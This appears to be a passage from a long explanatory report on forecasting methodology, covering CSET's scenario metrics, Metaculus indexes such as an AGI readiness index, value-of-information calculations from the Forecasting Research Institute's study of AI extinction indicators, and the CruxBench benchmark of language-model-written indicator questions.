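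Their own figures support them. If an analyst averages the predictors for each scenario, reversing the sign wherever the table has "against", Virtually Integrated scores 0.9, the tense scenario 0.3 and the domestic one −0.9. Virtually Integrated, which Page and colleagues had ranked last, scores highest only because of remote software jobs. Without that metric, it falls to −0.2 and the domestic scenario rises to 0.2. The pandemic had pushed companies into remote hiring regardless of US-China relations, so the metric with the largest departure in the table was also one of the hardest to interpret.

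### The crowd against the projection

CSET later checked the crowd's accuracy on the 16 metric questions that had resolved. For US-China trade in 2020, the projection was $635 billion, the crowd's mean forecast was $510 billion and the actual figure was $560 billion. Dividing the differences from the projection by the interval of $151 billion gives a forecast departure of −0.8 and an actual departure of −0.5. The crowd forecast too large a departure, but its error of 0.3 was still smaller than the projection's error of 0.5.

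Over all 16 metrics, the crowd's mean error was 0.34 and the projection's was about 0.55. CSET also compared the errors question by question, which is useful because one or two extreme metrics can dominate an average. The crowd was closer on eight questions and the projection on three, while on the other five their errors differed by less than 0.1. This is encouraging but far from conclusive, because if the two methods were equally good and the questions independent, the crowd would still be closer on at least eight of the eleven questions without near-ties about 11% of the time.

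CSET warned that the forecasts covered periods of different lengths and that some questions stayed open during the period being forecast, so forecasters could have looked at early data that the projection did not include. Where this risk seemed high, CSET recalculated the crowd forecast from an earlier date, and the difference was immaterial in every case it checked. It also decided to close future questions before the forecast period began. The forecasters also knew that there was a pandemic, while the projection used only past values of each metric, and this advantage is harder to remove. The crowd would probably find it harder to beat a projection in a year with less disruption.

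A crowd can beat a statistical baseline on average and still get the direction of an important indicator wrong. Some of the crowd's worst errors concerned defence spending on AI. The forecasters expected both contracts and grants to be well above the projection, but both fell below it. They also expected funding for facial recognition companies and media controversy about the technology to stay on trend, but both dropped significantly. The mistake about defence matters more for the scenarios because rising defence spending was one of the two trends that Page and colleagues had cited as evidence against the Virtually Integrated scenario.

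The test also did not show whether the metrics were good signs of what 2025 would be like. To find out, someone would first have to decide which scenario the real 2025 most resembled. That takes judgement, because Page and colleagues describe the scenarios as not directly observable and each one combines many developments. The real 2025 could match one scenario on trade and another on migration.

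### From scenarios to drivers

Foretell moved to the University of Maryland under the name INFER, and RAND relaunched it in September 2024 as the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The initiative uses issue decomposition, a method that Cultivate Labs, the company that built the platform, developed from techniques used by US intelligence analysts. Like Foretell, it breaks a broad topic down into questions with checkable answers, but it starts from an issue instead of a complete scenario. Analysts divide large drivers into sub-drivers and write questions about signals, which are metrics or events that show how a driver is developing. If the issue were China's progress in AI, one driver might be its access to computing power, a sub-driver its own chip production, and a signal the number of advanced chips its factories make next year.

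Analysts who start from an issue don't have to guess in advance which combinations of trends are worth describing. A world with falling tensions and a declining AI industry could appear in the answers even if nobody had written a scenario for it. But CSET had said in advance which direction of each predictor favoured which scenario, and a driver may have no such label. Measuring departure from a trend also requires past values, which a one-off event such as a new treaty doesn't have. A common scale is therefore harder to find, and recomposition depends more on judgement.

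*Integrated Strategic Forecasting* (Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman), a later joint paper by RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus, brings scenarios back. It proposes writing them first and then breaking them into drivers, sub-drivers and signals. Analysts keep the questions with the highest value of information, and use the forecasts and the forecasters' written reasons to update the scenarios. They also re-evaluate the scenarios when a question resolves in a surprising way or against an important assumption, much as Foretell treated surprises as a reason to reconsider.

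The RAND Forecasting Initiative has closed. Its archive preserves the forecasters' rankings and 298 scored questions out of 409 published, with each question's outcome and the crowd's forecast history. Researchers can use these to study accuracy on single questions, but they would still have to judge for themselves how each larger issue turned out.

### Scoring readiness for AGI

Metaculus combined forecasts into one number, which CSET had been unwilling to do. *Announcing Indexes* (Hickman, 2025) describes an index as a way to give a quantitative answer to a vague question, such as how ready the world will be for AGI in 2030, on a scale from −100 to 100. The index's author, who may be a person or a group, picks a set of forecasting questions, weights each by how informative it is, and decides whether a yes should move the index up or down. In July 2026, Metaculus listed three indexes, covering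 readiness for AGI (eight questions), how fast society adopts AI (21), and threats to American democracy (40).

The questions for Metaculus' *AGI Readiness Index* came from a workshop at The Curve, an AI conference, in November 2024. Participants had to assume that AGI would arrive in 2030 and name three things they would ask an oracle about the world just before it did. This prompt discourages questions with obvious answers. Participants also wanted the questions to overlap as little as possible, because two questions about nearly the same thing count it twice. They debated and rewrote the candidates, then each distributed ten points among them. This process produced eight questions, two of which tied for the most points. One was about laws requiring AI developers to follow their own published safety policies, accept outside audits and be transparent. The other was about a public list of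 AI safety incidents.

Hickman describes the index as a weighted average without spelling out the formula. A simple version that fits the description gives each question a score of

100 × (2*p* − 1)

where *p* is the probability of the good answer. Certainty of the good answer then scores 100, certainty of the bad answer −100, and an even chance 0. The index is the average of these scores, weighted by the points for each question. Here is a small invented example:

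| Question about 2030 | Weight | Good answer | Probability of yes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a law require outside safety audits of AI developers? | 5 | Yes | 60% | 20 |
| Will there be a public list of AI safety incidents? | 3 | Yes | 80% | 60 |
| Will thieves have stolen a leading AI model? | 2 | No | 30% | 40 |

The index is (5 × 20 + 3 × 60 + 2 × 40) / 10 = 36. If the probabilities are right, 36 is the expected value of the index once all three questions have resolved. It is not the probability of being ready or of any other event.

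Very different worlds can also have the same value. A world with audits, no incident list and a stolen model scores 0, as does a world with no audits, an incident list and no theft. Anyone who thinks a theft would make audits nearly useless will consider the first world much worse prepared, but a weighted average cannot reflect this, because each answer adds or subtracts the same amount regardless of the other answers.

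The workshop participants chose their questions on the assumption that AGI arrives in 2030. However, Metaculus planned to add a question, without that assumption, about whether a global treaty on sharing the benefits of AI will exist before January 2, 2030. A forecaster answering it as written has to average over worlds in which AGI is close and worlds in which it is decades away. Governments might be much more likely to sign such a treaty if AGI looked close, so the forecast could understate readiness in the case that the index is about.

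### When the index moves and readiness does not

If news lowers the probability of the audit law in the example to 50% and raises that of the incident list to 90%, the index falls from 36 to 32. If the author had instead given the incident list five points and the law three, the index would have started at 44, and the same news would have raised it to 48. Two authors with the same forecasts but these different weights would disagree about whether the world was becoming better prepared, and neither could prove the other wrong, because no later event will show which weights were correct.

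The direction of a question can also mislead. An incident list is good news if governments set it up as a precaution, but they might instead set it up after a string of serious accidents exposed how badly prepared they were. If the probability of a list rose from 80% to 95% for that reason, the index in the example would rise from 36 to 45, with the other two forecasts unchanged. A careful author could add a question about accidents, but its weight and direction would also be open to dispute.

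There are similar doubts about who chooses the questions. For Metaculus' *U.S. Democracy Threat Index*, Bright Line Watch, a nonpartisan group of political scientists, selected 39 indicators in six areas, including elections, civil liberties and the rule of law. Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index*, a blog post that is broadly favourable to the index, points to a question on bribery that counts purchases of an official's cryptocurrency as a possible bribe, which the post regards as a form of corruption found so far only among Republicans. Leaving it out would have biased the question against Democrats, but including it could mean that the selectors had searched harder for Republican forms of corruption, and the forecasts cannot show whether they did.

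Choosing an index's questions late can also bias its values for earlier years. The democracy index dates from 2025, and its values for 2021 to 2024 come from checking which of its questions would already have resolved yes in those years. A rise since then may mean that democracy has weakened, or that people writing questions in 2025 preferred ones about new threats. Astral Codex Ten puts more trust in changes after the list was fixed. The forecast index for 2027 and 2028 peaked at 47% in late 2025 and then settled at 39%, and the post suggests that smoothly run special elections may have reassured people. This explanation is a guess made afterwards, but nobody could have picked the questions to fit the fall. On this view, an index becomes more trustworthy as its fixed list of questions gets older. The advantage is less clear for AI, since a list from 2024 could omit whatever matters most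 by 2030.

People could also try to manipulate an influential index. Page and colleagues acknowledged that forecasters might skew their answers to promote a policy. Metaculus told Astral Codex Ten that its security was good and that medians resist manipulation better than means do. A median protects against a minority of extreme forecasts, but not against an index author who chooses slanted weights.

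Hickman expected people to dispute the weights, and wrote that an index without any pushback would be a poor one. An index's author can choose weights that are what she called "vibes-based", but could also base them on value of information, as measured in *Conditional Trees*. That report, by McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, partly inspired the indexes. To use its measure, the author would have to define a target question and ask forecasters how each possible answer to the index's questions would change their estimate for the target. Metaculus designed its indexes to spare authors that work.

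## Choosing indicators by how much they would change a forecast

Forecasters can judge an indicator by how much they expect its answer to reduce their uncertainty about the target question. This quantity is the indicator's value of information, or VOI. It is high when the answer could move the target forecast a long way and is hard to guess in advance. (Decision analysts use the same name for what a person gains by making a better-informed decision, which is a different quantity.)

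### Two indicators of a 10% risk

The calculation starts from entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. For an event with probability *p*, the entropy in bits is

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, an event with a 10% chance has 0.469 bits, and an event that is certain to happen or certain not to happen has 0.

VOI is the entropy of the current target forecast minus the entropy that the forecaster expects to be left with once the indicator resolves. If U means that the target question resolves yes, and C that the indicator does, then

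VOI = H(P(U)) − P(C) × H(P(U | C)) − P(not C) × H(P(U | not C))

Suppose a forecaster gives the target event a 10% chance and is considering two indicators. The first has a 20% chance of resolving yes. A yes would raise her forecast to 30%, and a no would lower it to 5%. The second has a 1% chance of resolving yes. A yes would raise her forecast to 90%, and a no would lower it to about 9.2%.

| | First indicator | Second indicator |
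|---|---|---|
| Chance of yes | 20% | 1% |
| Target forecast after yes | 30% | 90% |
| Target forecast after no | 5% | 9.2% |
| Entropy after yes (bits) | 0.881 | 0.469 |
| Entropy after no (bits) | 0.286 | 0.443 |
| Expected entropy (bits) | 0.405 | 0.443 |
| VOI (bits) | 0.064 | 0.026 |

For each indicator, the average of the two possible later forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, must equal the current forecast of 10%. A forecaster who expects the result to raise or lower the forecast on average should already have changed it.

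The first indicator has about two and a half times the value of information (VOI) of the second, even though a yes on the second would change the forecast far more. The second has a 99% chance of resolving no, which would lower the forecast by less than one percentage point.

### Percentage of the maximum

A yes on the second indicator would move the forecaster from 10% to 90%, but those two forecasts have the same entropy because they are equally far from certainty. On this calculation, the whole gain comes from a no, even though a no would change the forecast much less.

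McCaslin and colleagues, who used VOI in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees* (2024), calculated it in a way that gives the yes its due. They measured each possible change of mind with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which statisticians use to measure how far one probability distribution is from another. For a forecast that moves from *p* to *q*, it is

D = *q* log₂ (*q* / *p*) + (1 − *q*) log₂ ((1 − *q*) / (1 − *p*))

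VOI is then the average of D over the two answers, weighted by their probabilities. For the second indicator, D is 2.54 bits after a yes and 0.0005 bits after a no. The weighted average is again 0.026 bits, but nearly all of it now comes from the yes. In a footnote, McCaslin and colleagues treat the divergence after a yes as equal to the fall in entropy after a yes, but in this example the divergence is 2.54 bits and the fall in entropy is zero. The two formulas agree only after averaging over both answers, and only if the forecasts are consistent with one another.

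The researchers got consistent forecasts by asking for just three numbers, P(U), P(C) and P(U | C), and working out P(U | not C) from them. The institute's software package for these calculations, *voivod*, has a separate function for surveys that ask for all four.

VOI in bits is hard to compare between people, because someone who is nearly certain has little uncertainty to reduce. McCaslin and colleagues therefore divide each person's VOI by its maximum possible value, the entropy of that person's target forecast, and call the result the percentage of maximum VOI. It is 13.6% for the first indicator above and 5.5% for the second.

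The adjustment makes a big difference for sceptics. One of the institute's superforecasters gave human extinction from AI a 0.1% chance, and thought that a certain warning sign had a 0.5% chance of appearing and would raise that figure to 10% if it did. The sign's VOI is only about 0.003 bits, but that is 25% of the maximum. The percentage is high because half of the risk this forecaster saw, 0.05% (0.5% of 10%), came from cases where the sign appears.

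### Interviews and ratings

McCaslin and colleagues ran their project from May 2022 to October 2023 to find out whether structured interviews produce better indicators than the questions already on forecasting platforms. Their target question was whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as a world population below 5,000.

They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. The interviewees first gave their own probability of extinction. They then brainstormed events possible by an early date, often 2030, that would change this probability most, usually by raising it. They picked the best event or combined several, gave their new probability of extinction if it happened, and repeated the exercise for later dates such as 2050 and 2070. To exclude very unlikely events like the second indicator above, the researchers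 asked for events with at least a 10% chance of happening, though they report that people still leaned towards dramatic and improbable ones. The researchers offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

The researchers found the experts through their funders and their own contacts, so the group was not a cross-section of the field. Thirteen of the 21 put the risk of extinction above 10%. To include some less worried people, the researchers chose three superforecasters who put it below 10%.

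Staff at the institute turned the interviewees' ideas into 75 questions, although the published list marks several as never completed. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute rating each question, and the researchers used these ratings, among other criteria, to choose a shorter list. In the main survey, the superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each of 13 questions, 11 from the interviews and two from Metaculus. A later survey added two questions from the interviews and eight from forecasting platforms, bringing the totals to 13 from interviews and 10 from platforms.

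Many of the superforecasters' first answers were logically inconsistent. Someone who gives extinction a 0.1% chance cannot consistently think that an event has a 10% chance of happening and would raise the risk to 5%, because 10% of 5% is already a risk of at least 0.5%. The survey software prompted people to revise such answers, and the researchers followed up on any that remained.

### Turning a worry into thresholds

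One expert proposed a "warning shot" in which AI locks many people out of control over some important administrative part of their lives. In the expert's version, it would cause significant harm, and the response would be inadequate. The question writers called this administrative disempowerment. Their question resolves yes if, by 2030, AI systems in some country do any one of the following:

- freeze all or a substantial part of the assets of at least 1% of the population, or domestic assets worth at least 0.5% of GDP, for a year or more
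- keep at least 5% of voting-age citizens in a liberal democracy from taking part in a national election
- restrict the movement of more than 3% of residents for at least three months
- restrict access to the internet, or to legal parts of it, for more than 10% of the population for at least three months
- legally restrict more than 5% of citizens' access to certain housing or jobs for at least a year

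The question includes real figures for comparison. For example, felony convictions bar about 2.5% of voting-age Americans from voting, which is half the election threshold. A clairvoyant could probably answer this question, although there could be some argument over when an AI system is "responsible" for a restriction.

But the question omits the expert's conditions about significant harm and an inadequate response. It might resolve yes if a government used AI to enforce its own censorship on a tenth of its people, even if officials stayed in control throughout. Different readings of the criteria may help explain why one superforecaster gave the question a 0.5% chance while the other seven averaged 18%.

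The writers also tried to raise each question's VOI by adjusting thresholds and dropping conditions that made a yes or a no nearly certain. This is sensible up to a point, because people learn little from an answer they already expect. But a looser threshold can replace the event that would have alarmed the expert with a milder, more common one. Forecasters then have to rate the event as written, without assuming that it means what the expert had in mind.

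### The comparison with popular questions

The table shows scores, as percentages of the maximum, for the superforecasters' top five questions and three others that experts rated highly. An AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues the goals its developers intend. Deep learning is the technique behind most current AI.

| Indicator | Resolves by | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and a panel finds that the world's response has not reduced the danger | 2050 | 6.3% | Not asked |
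| Administrative disempowerment | 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI system because it seeks power | 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| A panel judges that extinction-level pathogens will be feasible and fairly cheap to make | 2030 | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Spending on AI is high, alignment looks hard, and politicians pay little attention to safety | 2070 | 0.5% | 10.2% |
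| No AI system is both highly capable and apparently aligned | 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |
| A machine outscores graduate students on a general test (platform question) | 2040 | 0.1% | 4.2% |

McCaslin and colleagues used only the superforecasters' ratings for their main comparison. The seven interview questions resolving by 2030 scored an average of 1.2% of the maximum, nine times the average for popular questions from Metaculus and another forecasting platform, Manifold Markets (*p* = .025). If the two kinds of question were equally informative, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in 40. Among questions resolving later, the interview questions scored eleven times as high as the popular ones, but the evidence is weaker (*p* = .10).

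Some of the popular questions had almost no bearing on extinction. Two scored 0.00%: whether AI will generate a full-length film from a prompt, and whether a language model will beat a top chess grandmaster. McCaslin and colleagues point out that platforms are not designed to find informative indicators, so it is unsurprising that a deliberate search did better. The platform questions also covered different topics. Harms caused by AI accounted for 20% of the topic labels the researchers gave to the interview questions, but only 7% for the platform questions.

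Most of the disempowerment question's score came from one superforecaster, the person described above, whose rating was 25% of the maximum. The other seven ratings average about 0.5%. But the ninefold difference is not entirely due to that question. The other six interview questions for 2030 average about 0.8%, which is still at least six times the platform average.

A more serious doubt concerns how the researchers selected the questions. They chose most of the interview questions because they had rated well in an earlier round, and the platform questions because many people had forecast on them. To check the effect of this filter, they also included two interview questions drawn at random from those with low early ratings. These scored 0.02% and 0.26%, within the range of the platform questions, so some of the advantage may come from filtering rather than the interviews. A fairer test would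 apply the same filter to all 265 platform questions the researchers collected.

Experts might also have produced a different result. They rated only two of the platform questions, but one of these, about a machine outscoring graduate students, was their third most informative question out of 13.

Even the best indicators would leave most of the uncertainty unresolved. By the superforecasters' ratings, learning whether administrative disempowerment happens by 2030 would remove less than 4% of their uncertainty about extinction on average. Most platform questions would remove almost none, so a question nine times as informative would still remove little.

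### Worried experts and sceptical superforecasters

A separate group of 11 experts provided the expert ratings. On average, they gave extinction a 17% chance, compared with the superforecasters' 0.25%. Because time was limited, each expert rated only three or six questions, so each question got four to six ratings.

Both groups valued some questions about concrete harm, such as the disempowerment question. The experts also gave high scores to questions about alignment, but the superforecasters showed little interest in them. McCaslin and colleagues call this weak evidence of a difference, because the samples were small and people's ratings changed considerably over time. They also could not separate the effect of worry from that of expertise, since all the experts were worried and none of the superforecasters were.

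The two groups sometimes disagreed about whether an outcome should raise or lower the forecast. If no capable and aligned AI exists by 2070, the experts would on average multiply their extinction forecast by 1.5. The superforecasters would multiply theirs by 0.8, perhaps because they would take it as a sign that nobody had built AGI at all.

VOI scores hide disagreements about whether an indicator should raise or lower a forecast, because they depend only on the size of the change. Suppose that two forecasters both give the target a 10% chance and an indicator a 50% chance. If the indicator resolves yes, one would move to 15% on the target and the other to 5%, and if it resolves no, they would do the reverse. Each would give the indicator about 4.5% of the maximum score, so their mean score is also 4.5%, yet the average of their target forecasts would stay at 10% under either outcome. Anyone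 who wants to use an indicator as a warning therefore needs to see the conditional forecasts as well as the score.

The experts would on average multiply their extinction forecast by 1.9 if the disempowerment question resolved yes. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary was surprised by the increase, since a warning shot could also frighten leaders and the public into taking the danger seriously, which would lower the risk. The institute replied that very few experts had rated the question and that they may have thought this kind of event would not provoke a useful reaction. It added that a similar group in its adversarial collaboration on AI risk expected to become less worried after warning shots that killed many people or did great damage.

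The experts found questions resolving between 2040 and 2070 much more informative than those resolving by 2030, with average VOI scores of 5.9% and 0.63% (p = .043). This is the same trade-off between rigor and relevance, and VOI does not settle it because a late answer counts as much as an early one. A question about whether AI has caused extinction by the end of 2099 would score close to 100% but be useless as a warning. An indicator whose criteria overlap with the target's also gets part of its score from repeating the target question. Anyone building a list of indicators therefore needs a deadline and a rule against overlap in addition to VOI scores.

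### How much weight the ratings can bear

Eight raters are too few to establish a ranking. After correcting for the number of comparisons, McCaslin and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the average scores of any two questions, in either group. They also simulated other samples of raters. Among the questions resolving by 2030, the disempowerment question scored higher than the others 83% of the time, and the pathogen question, on which the superforecasters agreed most, did so 75% of the time.

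The superforecasters were also inconsistent with themselves. For questions resolving by 2030, their one-minute ratings had a correlation of only 0.03 with the 20-minute ratings the same people gave two months later. Every superforecaster first gave the question on deep learning revenue a score of zero, but it came second in the longer survey. The superforecaster who rated the disempowerment question at 25% of the maximum in the longer survey had rated it at 1.8% after a minute's thought.

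Questions resolving later had a correlation of 0.99, but one question may have inflated it. The question about a million deaths scored highly both times because of one extreme rating. For most of the other later questions, the correlation was between 0.1 and 0.4. The published scores come from the slower survey, which should be better, but nobody has tested whether the same people would repeat their 20-minute answers.

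Very small probabilities add to the difficulty because a forecast can quadruple while hardly seeming to change. Five of the seven participants gave the same forecast in July 2023 and in a follow-up survey the next year. The group's whole increase came from two superforecasters, one who quadrupled a forecast of 0.1% and one who started at 1% and ended at 4.2%.

The method is also labor-intensive. It took 24 interviews, months of question writing and many hours of conditional forecasting, and the experts were much less keen on rating questions than on being interviewed. To save the experts' time, the researchers had asked five colleagues who knew their views to rate questions in their place during filtering. For the 2030 questions, these stand-ins' ratings were negatively correlated with the experts' own. One of the two questions picked at random from the low-rated ones, about AI systems buying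 goods on their own, ranked second with the experts. The researchers may therefore have discarded some of the most informative questions.

McCaslin and colleagues suggest writing only one or two questions per interview, or using language models for part of the work. Researchers can also avoid asking for conditional forecasts. *CruxBench* (2026), for example, estimates the value of information (VOI) from price changes on prediction markets.

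A larger and cheaper survey would still measure only how much people expect to change their minds. Someone who firmly believes that comets foretell wars will give a high VOI to a question about next year's comets. That score would accurately describe the person's beliefs, but it wouldn't help anyone predict wars. Forecasts about AI and extinction presumably have a better basis, but McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence on whether people's conditional forecasts are accurate, and almost none over such long periods. People may also misjudge how they would react to an event once it had happened and they knew the details.

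McCaslin and colleagues have since posted the extinction question, four of the top indicators and the matching conditional questions on Metaculus. Responses from more forecasters could show whether the ratings are typical. It is harder to check whether the indicators carry information about extinction, because that would require outcomes for the extinction question, or at least for similar questions that resolve sooner.

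### Different indicators for different people

VOI scores for single indicators can't just be added together. If two indicators each have a VOI of 0.064 bits but always resolve the same way, learning both answers yields only 0.064 bits. To account for such overlap, McCaslin and colleagues asked seven superforecasters about all 16 combinations of answers to four indicators: disempowerment, pathogens, a million deaths and power-seeking.

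Across the resulting full conditional tree, the superforecasters' average chance of extinction was 0.94%. Their forecast rose to 6.2% in worlds where the pathogen and mass-death questions both resolve yes, and they gave such worlds a 2.8% chance. Their forecast would be 10.7 times the average if all four questions resolved yes, and 0.3 times the average if none did. Each added indicator doubles the number of combinations to forecast, so a tree with ten indicators would need 1,024 forecasts.

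People may also disagree about which indicators overlap. Molly Hickman discusses this in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* (2025), an essay on her work with Rajashree Agrawal. They argue that people who disagree often think with different basic concepts, which they call primitives. In their example, Arjun thinks in terms of "institutional competence". If he learns that a government handled one crisis well, he expects it to handle another well, so a question about the second crisis adds little for him. Bernice thinks of the two crises separately and needs both questions.

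A list chosen for Arjun would therefore leave out something important to Bernice, and a list chosen for her would seem repetitive to him. Hickman and Agrawal suggest that Arjun and Bernice each build a tree and then make forecasts on the other's. This would help them see whether they disagree about how likely the indicators are, how much each one matters or how the indicators are related. Hickman and Agrawal think the effort is most worthwhile for emerging technologies, where even experts disagree about what causes what.

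Hickman and Agrawal also want the exercise to help people work out what they think. Suppose an expert first gives the target event a 10% chance. She then gives a related event a 20% chance, and the target a 40% chance if the related event happens and 6.25% if it doesn't. The weighted average of those answers puts the target at 13%, which conflicts with her first estimate. Hickman and Agrawal calculate VOI without making her resolve the conflict, because they take her change of mind as a sign that the related event is informative.

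The two formulas for VOI now give very different answers. Starting from her original 10%, the divergence formula gives 0.100 bits and the entropy formula gives 0.005. If she first revises her forecast to 13%, both give 0.093. The extra 0.007 bits in the first figure come from her having thought about the question, which she has already done, and not from anything she would learn when the indicator resolves. For choosing indicators to watch, it is safer to make people reconcile their answers first. (Hickman and Agrawal's published code also uses base-10 logarithms although it labels the results as bits, so they need multiplying by about 3.3.)

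There is little evidence so far that personal trees improve anyone's forecasts. Hickman and Agrawal tried question-writing at Manifest, a forecasting conference, in 2023. Half the participants wrote indicator questions for hard long-run questions, and the other half rated the indicator questions by making conditional forecasts. This very small test measured how informative the questions seemed, not whether anyone's forecasts became more accurate.

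Personal trees suit two people who want to understand why they disagree. A government office or a public dashboard needs one list that many people can follow. Whoever compiles it can at least favour indicators that matter to more than one camp. Of the 13 questions that both of the institute's groups rated, three were in the top half for each group: administrative disempowerment, the shutdown of a power-seeking system, and high spending on AI combined with hard alignment and little political attention. Only the question about administrative disempowerment resolves by 2030.

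## Indicator questions written by language models

Few organisations could repeat the Forecasting Research Institute's long round of expert interviews for every target question. Language models can write candidate indicators in seconds, but someone still has to find out which ones are informative, and asking experts to rate them would bring back much of the work that using a model saves. Bosse and colleagues measured whether model-written subquestions improved the final forecasts, but not which subquestions helped.

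*CruxBench*, which researchers at the University of Chicago and the Forecasting Research Institute released in September 2026, uses prediction markets to assess how informative indicator questions are. If the price of a bet on the target question jumps when an indicator resolves, traders presumably found the answer informative. The researchers call such an indicator a crux.

### How CruxBench scores a question

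The target questions come from the prediction market Polymarket, where the price of a "yes" can be read as a probability. Starting from 108,101 markets, the researchers kept 293 that had resolved, had lasted at least 60 days and had enough trading. They left out sports, cryptocurrency and weather. They then took four steps:

1. For each target, they picked a random window of up to 30 days, starting in September 2025 or later. Each of eight language models read up to ten news articles from before the window and wrote one yes/no question that had to resolve within it. The models could not search the web.
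2. Another model, the resolver, searched the news, decided whether the answer was yes or no, and recorded when it became known. A further model checked the times. When the researchers went through a sample by hand, they agreed with the resolver on both answer and date in 92.6% of cases.
3. They took the target's average price in the 24 hours before that time and in the 24 hours after it.
4. They calculated the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two prices and averaged it over all 293 targets. A question without a clear answer scored zero, so a model could not gain by being vague.

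### Seeing only one of two futures

An indicator's value of information (VOI) depends on both of its possible answers, but a market has a price only for the answer that occurred. The researchers also don't know how likely traders thought each answer was.

They get round this by averaging over many questions. Take the earlier indicator with a 20% chance of resolving yes, which would move the target forecast from 10% to 30% after a yes and to 5% after a no. The divergence is 0.222 bits after a yes and 0.024 after a no, and neither equals the indicator's VOI of 0.064. But among 100 indicators like this one, about 20 would resolve yes and 80 no, and the average divergence would be

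(20 × 0.222 + 80 × 0.024) / 100 = 0.064

The average score is therefore a fair estimate of how informative a model's questions are, but the score of any single question may be far too high or too low.

CruxBench's method works only if market prices don't drift predictably. If markets at 30% tended to rise to 35% by the next day whatever happened, CruxBench would count the rise as information. The researchers checked 2,088 pairs of before and after prices, sorted into ten groups by the earlier price. In every group, the average later price was within one percentage point of the average earlier price. This is good evidence against a general drift, but it can't show what caused any particular price change.

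The fall in entropy also has the right average, and the researchers report it as an alternative. Under this measure, GPT-5.4 drops from third to sixth in the ranking, DeepSeek V3.1 rises from fourth to second, and no model does significantly better than random timing. The researchers reasonably prefer the divergence because it is usually less noisy when price changes are small. Still, 293 questions are evidently too few to rank models of similar ability.

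### Slightly better than random timing

The table compares the models with two baselines. Random timing is the average score over every hour in the window, which is the expected score of a question that resolves at a random time. The hindsight maximum is the score of the best hour.

| Author of the questions | Score (bits) | Average price change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 | 2.7 |
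| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.014 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.012 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.012 | 2.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.010 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.010 | 1.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.009 | 1.9 |
| Random timing | 0.007 | 1.9 |
| Hindsight maximum | 0.129 | 13.1 |

A market move from 50% to 55% scores about 0.007 bits, and a move from 50% to between 57% and 58% scores about 0.016. Only the top three models beat random timing by a statistically significant margin, and the researchers did not correct for making eight comparisons. With a standard correction, the results for Gemini and GPT-5.4 would no longer be significant. The hindsight maximum is not a realistic goal, since the largest price change in a month may come from something nobody could have foreseen.

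The scores seem to measure an ability. Across eight models, they have a correlation of 0.90 with an index of general capability that the research group Epoch AI builds from more than 50 benchmarks. Eight models is a small sample, but a correlation that high is unlikely to be luck. Newer models may therefore write better questions. The researchers could not test newer models, because those models' training data might include the outcomes of the events.

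They also tested whether the questions improve forecasts. Three other models forecast each target as of the start of the window, once from the news articles alone and once with a crux and its answer added. With the cruxes written by Claude Opus 4.6, the average Brier score improved from 0.198 to 0.176. A real forecaster would not have the answer, which lay up to 30 days in the future. The researchers included it deliberately, to isolate what a crux's answer contributes.

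Part of the gain may come from having any news from the future. Cruxes from all eight models improved the Brier score, including those from models that did no better than random timing. GPT-5.4's cruxes ranked third but helped only a little. Many were about announcements or declared intentions, which can move a market without revealing much about what will happen.

The answers to the cruxes were only weakly linked to the outcomes of the targets. Cruxes resolved yes in 32.4% of cases where the target later resolved yes, and in 29.5% of cases where it didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. This comparison may understate the link, because a yes to some cruxes makes the target less likely, and these can cancel out the cruxes where a yes makes it more likely. For example, a yes to "Will the talks collapse?" makes a peace treaty less likely.

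### "Arrested" or "arrested and charged"

After jewels were stolen from the Louvre in October 2025, Polymarket traders bet on whether any would be returned by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote an indicator question on whether French police would publicly identify or arrest a suspect, and DeepSeek V3.1 wrote one on whether a suspect would be both arrested and formally charged. On October 25, news of two arrests raised the market price from about 24% to 43%, and Claude's question scored 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later, when traders had already taken the arrests into account, and DeepSeek's question scored 0.002 bits.

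The stricter question scored badly because CruxBench measures how much an answer adds, on the day it arrives, to what traders who have followed the news already know. That is a sensible way to test an early warning. But the stricter question was still informative, since someone who had missed the news would learn at least as much from hearing that police had arrested and charged a suspect as from hearing only of the arrest. If arrests usually lead to charges, the two wordings might work equally well for a dashboard that people read once a year.

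CruxBench probably undervalues questions whose answer emerges slowly. About 64% of the cruxes resolved no simply because the event had not happened by the deadline. Traders can adjust the price gradually as the deadline approaches, so only the last part of the change falls within the 48 hours around it.

A broad question can also score well without being a good indicator. One target was whether NewJeans, a South Korean pop group in a dispute with its label, would perform again in 2025. Llama 3.3 70B's question was whether the group or its members would make a public statement about their plans. They announced their return on November 12, and the question scored 0.502 bits. But it would also have resolved yes if they had announced that they were splitting up. Gemini 3.1 Pro's question was whether anyone would officially announce a new release, event or performance. A yes would have been much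 easier to interpret, but the question resolved no and scored almost nothing.

Such differences in wording are common. Among pairs of very similar questions with numerical thresholds, 84% had different thresholds and 24% got different answers. The resolver also could not settle some of the questions, from about 5% of those written by Claude Opus 4.6 to 14% of those by Llama 3.3 70B. In a sample of 50 of the unsettled questions, half relied on data the resolver couldn't get, and about a third on things that are hard to observe. One was whether at least two women would appear on the cover of *TIME* within a certain period, and answering no would require checking every issue from that period.

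### What a model's own forecasts disagree about

*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can name in advance the facts its forecast depends on. The researchers had a model forecast the same event many times and compared the reasoning it wrote each time. They define a crux as a factual question on which these forecasts disagree and whose answer might have changed the conclusion.

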